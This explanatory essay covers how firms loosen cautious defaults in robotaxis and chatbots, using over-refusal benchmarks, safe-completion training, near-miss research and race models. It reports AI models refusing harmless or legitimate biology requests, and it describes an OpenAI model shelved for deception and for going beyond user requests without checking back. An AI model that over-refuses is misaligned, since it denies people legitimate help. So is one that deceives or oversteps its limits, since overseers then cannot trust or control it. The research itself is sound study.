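The assumed figure of one in 100 is the weak point. Other vehicles often rear-ended Uber's test cars, but drivers also rear-end human-driven cars. To blame hesitant software, an investigator would need to know how many more rear-end strikes the automated cars suffer per mile than ordinary cars on the same roads, and how many of those strikes followed a stop that no hazard had prompted. Police usually blame the following driver, which settles liability but doesn't change whether the braking contributed to the crash.

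### Harmless questions refused

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a chatbot harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

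Because the benchmark has so many prompts, a group of language models was used to classify them as safe or unsafe. In a trial on 100 prompts, the group agreed with the majority label 93 percent of the time, while three hired workers agreed with it 71 to 78 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors the models, because their own verdict was one of the votes that determined the majority label. The models also labeled 16 percent of the unsafe prompts as safe, so a few of the refusals that the benchmark counts as errors may have been correct.

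Both tests remain in use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of these prompts that a model refuses, directly or indirectly. But a model that refuses nothing gets the best possible score, zero, so a useful test must also include requests that the model should treat with care.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this for biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target. In one set, the requests are for proteins that bind to a common human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) and a bacterial toxin on a US government control list (dual-use). They put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026, and added 15 plainly harmful requests that any model should refuse. The table shows seven of the models. Discrimination is the refusal rate for dual-use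 requests minus the rate for benign ones. This measure, called Youden's J, is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Discrimination (J) | Plainly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
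| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Kimi and Mistral had the highest and lowest refusal rates between them, but each refused benign requests about as often as dual-use ones. Grok refused all the plainly harmful requests and almost none of the benign ones, which is good evidence that a model can block obvious misuse without heavy over-refusal.

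Grok's lead over Opus 4.5 is less certain than it looks, because J counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. These requests still had a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well each model resists disguised harmful requests, which is a large part of what strict biology filters are for.

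When a model runs a chain of design tools for a legitimate researcher, a refusal at any step ends the whole job, so the researcher can lose more than one answer. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such work in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### From Claude 2.1 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, became notorious for refusing harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March, it reported that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused 35.1 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and that Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent.

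In a new constitution published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic wrote that the risks of excessive caution are as real as the risks of doing harm, and that failing to help usually has a downside even when it is the right choice. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could follow. This reasoning expresses the threshold formula in words, since the probability of misuse needed to justify a refusal falls as the potential harm rises.

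The same reasoning can justify becoming stricter. As models get better at biology, failing to refuse a harmful request becomes more dangerous. In RefusalBench, Claude's refusal rate for benign biology requests rose from 32.9 percent with Opus 4.5 to 76.6 percent with Opus 4.7. Its refusal rate for dual-use requests was already 100 percent, so the test could not show any gain in protection. Weidener and colleagues found that nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, and they think the refusals may come as much from a filter around the model as from the model itself.

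The filter was clearly responsible for Fable 5's refusals in June 2026. In the model's system card (its release safety report), Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on its standard tests, but some worse responses in conversations about self-harm. Yet the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8 percent of a broad set of tasks given to Fable 5 went to an older Claude model instead.

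Before the August update, the filter blocked some ordinary questions about lab results and symptoms. A less capable model answered them instead, so the people asking lost less than they would have from a flat refusal. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filter, which would have deprived everyone of the model. That is a fair defence of a broad filter as a temporary measure, provided the firm does narrow it.

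Anthropic has partly narrowed the filter. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than the less capable Opus 5. The company deliberately kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable in that area. After the August update, the filter still diverted professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development.

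### Safe completions

A chatbot can also do something between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models learned to guess from a request whether the user meant harm, then to comply fully or refuse outright. The researchers asked one of them, o3, for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, and it gave detailed figures. It refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, but a malicious user can easily change the wording.

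Safe-completion training asks instead whether the answer itself would be dangerous. It has two stages:

1. The trainers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and have a model reason about it. The model chooses between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the policy from the request and train the new model on what remains, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.
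2. The new model practises, and two scoring models rate each of its answers from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is h × s.

Suppose someone asks for information that could help build a weapon. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness and earns 0.1. General guidance that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1 and earn 0.6. On a harmless request, a full answer earns 1, so refusing costs the model almost everything. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

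Multiplying the scores can still reward a mildly unsafe answer more than a fully safe one. An answer with a mild violation that scores 0.7 for safety and 1 for helpfulness earns 0.7, while the fully safe answer earns 0.6. In their controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues saw slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. They think these failures were probably less severe, which is what such a reward would tend to produce.

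That experiment compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 2,000 pairs of answers to real ChatGPT requests. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30 percent. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training. On biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

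Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI's automatic grader scores refusals. It always gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, and gives a higher one to a refusal that includes some safety advice. This helps to explain why the largest rise, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests. The human preferences are better evidence that ordinary users benefit.

OpenAI also changed its policy. It previously refused requests that resembled a search for instructions for wrongdoing, and now it disallows only answers that would meaningfully help someone do it. Safe completions therefore combine a policy change with an improvement in discrimination. The model gets better at separating the dangerous parts of an answer from the harmless parts, rather than at recognising who is malicious. This makes a false alarm less harmful, because a legitimate user still receives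 something useful. Under the threshold formula, less harmful false alarms justify more caution, and GPT-5 was more cautious than o3 with the firework question. It withheld the figures that o3 had supplied and pointed the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, though a licensed technician might have preferred o3's answer.

### What refusals cost the firm

Users punish refusals heavily. On the website Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to separate ethical refusals from those caused by technical limits. Ethical refusals reduced a model's win rate from 36 percent to 8 percent, as reported in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026). The penalty was smaller when the request was highly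 sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

Those votes don't show that refusals caused the whole gap, since the requests that models refuse differ from the ones they answer. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare what users did next in each case. Of the 13 sets of conversations that gave precise estimates, seven showed that a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. For one model, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment. A firm that relies on the raw gap in its logs could therefore overstate the effect of refusals several times over.

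These were older models on research sites, and Kireyev measured only whether people continued the conversation. The loss may still be commercially serious. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

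None of this measures harm to users. When someone leaves because a chatbot won't help with a poison, only the firm loses, yet that person's vote counts the same as one from a nurse with a legitimate question about an overdose. Ratings can also favour the wrong behaviour. In the experiment behind *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with answers the system had made up than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, likewise found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial answers. A firm that is losing users to refusals can therefore recover some of its ratings by refusing more politely, without answering anything more dangerous.

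### The harms that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor guide to whether caution is justified, because people notice false alarms but rarely notice the harm that caution prevents. In the earlier fleet example, if one needless stop in 100 leads to a complaint, the firm receives 100 complaints under the cautious setting. Those complaints don't reflect the nine people its cars avoided hitting. Raising the threshold cuts complaints to ten, but the extra misses may take months to appear.

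This is a good reply to a firm that argues from complaint totals, but false alarms go unreported too. San Francisco's officials believed they knew of only a fraction of the stops, and a patient whose ambulance arrives late may never learn that a robotaxi was in the way. The reply also doesn't lessen documented harms, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay in the blackout, however many crashes Waymo's caution had prevented elsewhere.

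A firm can estimate much of what its caution prevents by replaying recorded stops in simulation to see what the car would have hit, or by asking experts to review a random sample of refused requests. Waymo's confirmation checks are an especially good source because staff answered each one. If staff almost always told the car to go ahead, the checks protected very few people. Each time they told it to wait for a real hazard, they prevented a mistake that the more decisive software now has to avoid on its own.

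## Where the pressure to loosen comes from

A firm that loosens a cautious default is usually responding to complaints, a cost target, a rival's launch, or a run of good luck that has made the caution look unnecessary. The firm can't tell from any of these whether the looser setting is safe.

### Complaints come daily and crashes rarely

Suppose the invented robotaxi fleet from the earlier table takes a year to make its million ambiguous detections. When the firm raises the threshold, false alarms fall from about 190 one week to about 19 the next. Misses triple, from one a year to three, but the fleet still has a 94 percent chance of getting through that first week without one, compared with 98 percent under the old setting. Its chance of going ten weeks without a miss is 56 percent.

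A team that can change the threshold weekly will therefore tend to judge each change by its false alarms, even if it takes crashes seriously, because no other measure responds quickly enough. After a serious crash the bias can reverse, since one death is more vivid than thousands of needless stops. Uber slowed its test cars only after the fatal crash in Tempe, though it had the same reasons to drive slowly before.

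The lopsidedness also affects careers. In *Bold or reckless?*, a study of attitudes to risk at work, people read about two fictional employees, one who took a risk and one who avoided it. When the risk had turned out well, they estimated a 79.0 percent chance that the risk-taker would be the one promoted. Real promotions may work differently. But when the hazard is rare, most people who loosen a setting will look successful for a while, whether or not they judged the risk well.

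### Learning from luck

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. In the third, the spacecraft failed. All three managers had made the same decisions. The lucky manager and the successful one received similar ratings, but the ratings of the manager whose spacecraft failed were significantly different.

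The second set of studies tested whether luck also changes what people do next. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes a version in which participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The experimenters told half the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that half chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

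Surviving a hazard can be real evidence that it is less dangerous than you thought, so it can be rational to worry less afterward. Someone who thinks the risk per storm is equally likely to be 40 percent or 5 percent should, after three safe crossings, be about 80 percent confident in the lower figure. Their expected risk then falls from 22.5 percent to about 12 percent. But the participants in both groups accepted that the risk was 40 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained the results, and concluded that the near misses mainly changed how dangerous the storm felt, without necessarily changing the odds people gave.

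Later work found the same tendency in more familiar decisions. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers asked about 100 business students and people interested in risk whether they would buy flood insurance for a new house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, a second heard of one the previous year, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who knew of near misses chose less insurance and sometimes none, and both risk experts and the public did this. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, pilots likewise judged fictional pilots who had close calls much as they judged those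 whose flights were uneventful.

The tendency persists even when the outcome was obviously luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants predicted five coin tosses, then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. Those who did well in the first round made riskier bets.

But near misses don't always make people bolder. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes near misses that people read as signs of resilience ("the house survived"), which encourage risk, from those they read as signs of vulnerability ("the tree almost hit the house"), which encourage precautions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) put both possibilities in the title of their paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Real-world evidence also counts against a simple effect. Many people in South Carolina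 evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm hit North Carolina. Dillon recounts a study by Dow and Cutter, which found that the wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

How a firm writes up its incidents may matter a good deal. "Passed pedestrian, no contact" and "would have hit the pedestrian if she had taken one more step" can describe the same half second of driving. A reviewer who sees only the first description will probably be more willing to approve the next loosening.

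### Fine-tuning and normalization

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), Starbuck and Milliken attributed the accident to a process that looks sensible at each step. Engineers build in generous margins because they are unsure what could go wrong. As successes accumulate, the margins look wasteful, so the organisation trims a cost, a test or some spare capacity. If nothing breaks, it trims again. Only a failure reveals that it has trimmed too much, so it tends to continue until something fails.

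Fine-tuning also helps engineers make products affordable, and some of the margins they remove are excessive. Starbuck and Milliken argued that managers tend to take a successful launch as evidence that the organisation is competent, though it might reveal little about the next launch, or even make it riskier by making people complacent. NASA launched nine shuttles in 1985, which gave its managers nine chances to draw that conclusion. A software team with weekly releases gets 52 a year, and this theory predicts that its loosening steps will come faster or get larger after a period without incidents.

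In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the same history and found that NASA and its contractor had mostly followed their own rules. This contradicted the usual account, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, found that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought more damage, they again formally acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. Each decision became a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what its original standards would have counted as a warning.

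In Vaughan's account, schedule and cost influenced what seemed reasonable to people who thought they were being careful. Asking whether anyone at a firm broke the rules or ignored a review would therefore miss the problem. If her theory is right, the firm would have many reviews on file, each comparing the new setting with the previous one.

Software engineers easily fall into that comparison because they routinely test a new version against the previous one. Suppose a release passes if it misses at most 5 percent more hazards than its predecessor, a difference small enough to attribute to noise. After 20 releases that each use the full allowance, the system misses about 2.7 times as many hazards as it did at the start, despite passing every test. Comparing each release with the original setting as well would reveal the increase by the third or fourth release.

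### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan studied one organisation, whereas Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offered a general model of how work becomes dangerous. It pictures the choices open to people at work as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Management supplies a "cost gradient" that pushes people away from financial failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures push them towards the safety boundary.

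People also vary how they do things from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. This variation has no overall direction by itself, but combined with the two gradients it produces a steady drift. Suppose a team changes a software threshold by 3 percent every week, up or down at random, and keeps only the changes that reduce complaints, which are the ones that loosen it. If the team keeps 26 changes in a year, the threshold more than doubles, although nobody proposed a change larger than 3 percent or decided to accept more risk.

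The safety boundary is hard to see partly because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. When one layer weakens, the others still work, so the weakening has no visible effect. Rasmussen argued that such layers are likely to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. How close one team is to the boundary also depends on what other teams have done. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and berths had each made locally reasonable decisions, but none could see the whole system. Uber's separate decisions about braking and staffing fit this pattern well.

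Adding margin can make a system safer, but Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use the margin up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to loosen only while they continue. He thought it more promising to identify the boundary of safe operation and show people where it is, and suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. A robotaxi firm could do something like this by replaying recorded hazards through each new software version and showing every team how many it hits.

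Safety campaigns may still help. Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied how NASA recognised near misses. According to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014), NASA recognised more of them when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's importance. That suggests managers can improve the recognition of near misses without waiting for a disaster.

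Rasmussen's model explains how many small choices can add up, but it is qualitative. It doesn't provide a way to calculate how strong the gradients are at a particular firm or how quickly the firm's settings will move. It also fits any outcome, because one can attribute drift to the gradients and a lack of drift to some opposing pressure. The model becomes testable only when someone specifies in advance what they expect to find in the firm's records.

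### Racing a rival

Competition can push a firm to loosen even if it has learned nothing new about its product. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

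A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ. It will refrain from this as long as

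s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader will therefore be no safer than Δ / e, its lead divided by the enmity, with safety capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the follower catches up until the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although neither team has become more reckless by temperament. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

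Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information about capabilities also increases it. A leading team that doesn't know how close its rivals are may keep some precautions it would drop if it knew the gap was small.

The model fits some products on sale today poorly, because it assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions only slow a team down. A robotaxi firm that loses one city can compete in the next, and a good safety record helps it win permits and passengers. The model fits better where firms believe that a few months' lead could be decisive, as some AI developers do. Even there, it shows only what rational teams would do under its assumptions, and is not evidence that any particular firm has cut a precaution because of such a race.

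### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some AI developers' policies allow them to loosen their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will test for and guard against severe risks from its models. The April 2025 version says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

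The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The argument that "others already do this" holds for only some hazards. If one widely available model already gives a would-be poisoner all the help a model could give, a second model with the same weakness may add little. But if a rival's robotaxi fleet kills ten people a year, a second fleet with equally loose settings will kill roughly ten more. The same is true of a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user, because that user is talking to one chatbot and is not affected by how cautious another firm's chatbot is. A reviewer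 who meets this argument can ask whether a second system would add to the harm or only duplicate what the first already makes possible.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and revised the policy's central commitment. In the 2023 version, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The revision separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the stricter measures into the second group. The company committed to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. It would still consider delaying development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

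Anthropic's reasons closely follow the race model. It argued that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Governments, whose action might have bound all developers, had also done less than the company had hoped.

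This is a loosening, since Anthropic may now proceed where it had earlier promised to stop. The reasoning could be right, but it depends on a prediction about what rivals would do during a pause, which nobody can check by testing a model. Anthropic also gains commercially if people believe the prediction. Its strongest defence is that it made the change openly, so critics could object to the actual decision, which they can't do when a firm quietly reinterprets an unchanged promise.

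### What Cruise lost

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its rule to leave the traffic lane. That rule makes sense after a minor crash but was disastrous with a person under the car.

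Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that the staff tried to play the full video, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other failings.

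California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

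Cruise's penalties and its settlement with the pedestrian came to about a thousandth of what General Motors had invested. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. The settlement was $8 million to $12 million, according to news reports. Losing its permits and then its backer hurt Cruise far more, and a firm considering a looser setting has to count that possibility among the consequences of a miss.

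The crash explains only part of the $10 billion. General Motors also cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. Much of the anger concerned what Cruise had failed to tell regulators, so another firm could rightly conclude that it must report crashes fully, yet become no more cautious about how its cars drive.

### Liability and insurance

Liability is supposed to make a firm count harm to outsiders. If courts made the invented robotaxi firm pay for all the harm it caused, it would have no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.001 to one of 0.0001. In practice, some victims never sue, others can't prove what the software did, and payments arrive years after the decision. A small firm may also be unable to pay. If it is worth $50 million and might cause $500 million of harm, it can lose only a tenth of that, so it will be tempted to set its threshold as if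 the harm were only $50 million.

Insurance can correct some of the lopsided feedback, because an insurer charges the firm now for the risk of a rare future crash. But the insurer can price a riskier setting only if it knows about the setting and has enough claims to estimate the effect, and both are difficult when the product changes weekly. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion leaves the firm bearing the risk itself, which encourages more caution at a wealthy company than at one with little to lose.

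### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. No harm had yet occurred outside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions.

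Checking back is a cautious default, so a model that does it less often has in effect loosened that default, even if nobody chose this. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new model to handle tasks much better without human help. Training that rewards finishing a task unaided could plausibly also teach a model to stop asking, though OpenAI has not said that this was the cause.

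OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win. Gangwar described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and two more models had come out the week before the cancellation. OpenAI stopped anyway and accepted headlines such as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Its alignment tests, which look for behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend, helped by deliberately provoking failures before the public could encounter any. Such tests let a firm learn that a change was bad without waiting for a rare failure in public use.

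The recent launches also made the decision easier, since OpenAI already had a strong new model on sale. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so it lost perhaps a month or two. Outsiders don't know how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released a model that narrowly missed the standard. The case shows that a release standard can hold under some pressure, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been behind its rivals with nothing else to sell.

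### Telling pressure from hindsight

Most accounts of drift start from an accident and work backwards, which makes them less convincing than they seem. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. Suppose 1,000 firms loosen a setting, 600 of them have near misses, and ten of those 600 later have a disaster. Near misses preceded every disaster, but 590 of the 600 firms that had them had no disaster. A researcher who studies only the ten disasters will learn nothing about the other 590 firms, or about what the ten did differently from them.

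The engineers who discussed Challenger's launch made a closely related mistake. They were worried about cold weather, so they looked at the seven earlier flights that had damaged O-rings in the booster joints, but they left out the undamaged flights. The seven had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Across all 23 flights, damage was clearly more common in the cold. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The forecast for Challenger was about 31°F. Cherry's *Challenger* uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data. Leaving out the successes hid a real danger here, but in accounts of drift it can make an ordinary history look as if it were leading to disaster.

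Warnings are also much easier to recognise afterwards. Engineers Ireland, discussing the article by Tinsley and colleagues, treats drivers' complaints of uncontrolled acceleration as near misses that went unheeded before a 2009 crash. Some complaints like these pointed to real faults in Toyota's cars, such as sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator. But NHTSA and NASA investigated and found no electronic fault, and they concluded that many of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Anyone reading the complaints before 2009 had to tell these two kinds of complaint apart without knowing which would matter.

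Knowing the outcome changes how people rate a decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a classic experiment about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision to operate more favourably than those who read that it had failed. Uber's reasons for restricting its brakes should likewise be judged no better or worse because of what happened in Tempe.

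The hindsight objection doesn't refute the theories, because the near-miss experiments assigned people to conditions at random and so don't depend on picking out disasters. But the experiments can't show that the same tendency caused a particular firm's decision. Showing that requires records made before anyone knew the outcome.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
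|---|---|---|
| Lopsided feedback | Proposals cite complaints and give no estimate of misses | The firm rejects changes that cut complaints because simulated misses rise |
| Learning from luck | Steps get larger after quiet periods, with no new tests | Quiet periods have no effect on the size or pace of changes |
| Normalization of deviance | Reviews compare each setting only with the last | Reviews return to the original standard and sometimes restore it |
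| Rasmussen's drift | Several teams weaken protections against one hazard, unaware of each other | One group tracks all the protections and blocks some changes |
| Competition | Settings move soon after rivals' launches | Settings move when test results arrive, whatever rivals do |

Timing is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a firm faces launch pressure in eight weeks of the year and makes 12 of its 20 loosenings in those weeks. An even spread would put about three there, and chance alone would produce 12 or more less than once in 100,000 tries. But engineers finish all sorts of work before a launch, so a reviewer should also count the changes that made the system stricter. Pressure becomes a much better explanation if only the loosenings cluster in those weeks, because the release calendar would explain a cluster of both. The test doesn't work when a firm is always launching something,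 which limits what anyone can infer from Waymo's cars becoming more assertive while the company was expanding.

It also helps to know who asked for a change and which metric they hoped to improve. Uber's records show more than one motive, since the product team wanted a smooth demonstration ride and the engineers cited safety. The metric behind OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is easier to identify, because the company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A commercial request can still lead to a good change, as when complaints about needless stops prompt a firm to build a better detector. Knowing where a request came from mainly helps the reviewer predict which evidence is likely to be missing. For example, a growth team's proposal will seldom include a count of misses.

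A firm should also keep a record of the proposals it rejected. If it has approved all 40 requests to loosen a setting, all 40 may have been sound, but nobody has yet seen its review process reject a request.

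## Whether the system improved or only the setting moved: Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's managers have said publicly that they made its robotaxis more assertive, and that the company needed this to grow. Bystanders can see that the cars hesitate less, but not whether the cars' judgement improved or Waymo only raised the threshold for hesitating. Telling which happened requires evidence about the mistakes the cars now make. Waymo has published little of this evidence, but its recall filings describe some failures in enough detail to show what kind of mistake caused them.

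### Google's polite cars

In 2015, engineers at Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, were already trying to make the cars less timid. That September the New York Times described an early test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward. Chris Urmson, who then led the project, said the cars were a little more cautious than they needed to be and that Google wanted them to drive more like people.

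In one change early in 2016, Google programmed its cars to move to the right edge of a wide lane before turning right. Human drivers usually do this so that they don't hold up the traffic behind them while they wait to turn. On 14 February a test car in Mountain View, California, moved right to prepare for a turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It let some traffic pass, then pulled back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph and struck the side of a city bus travelling at about 15 mph, but nobody was hurt.

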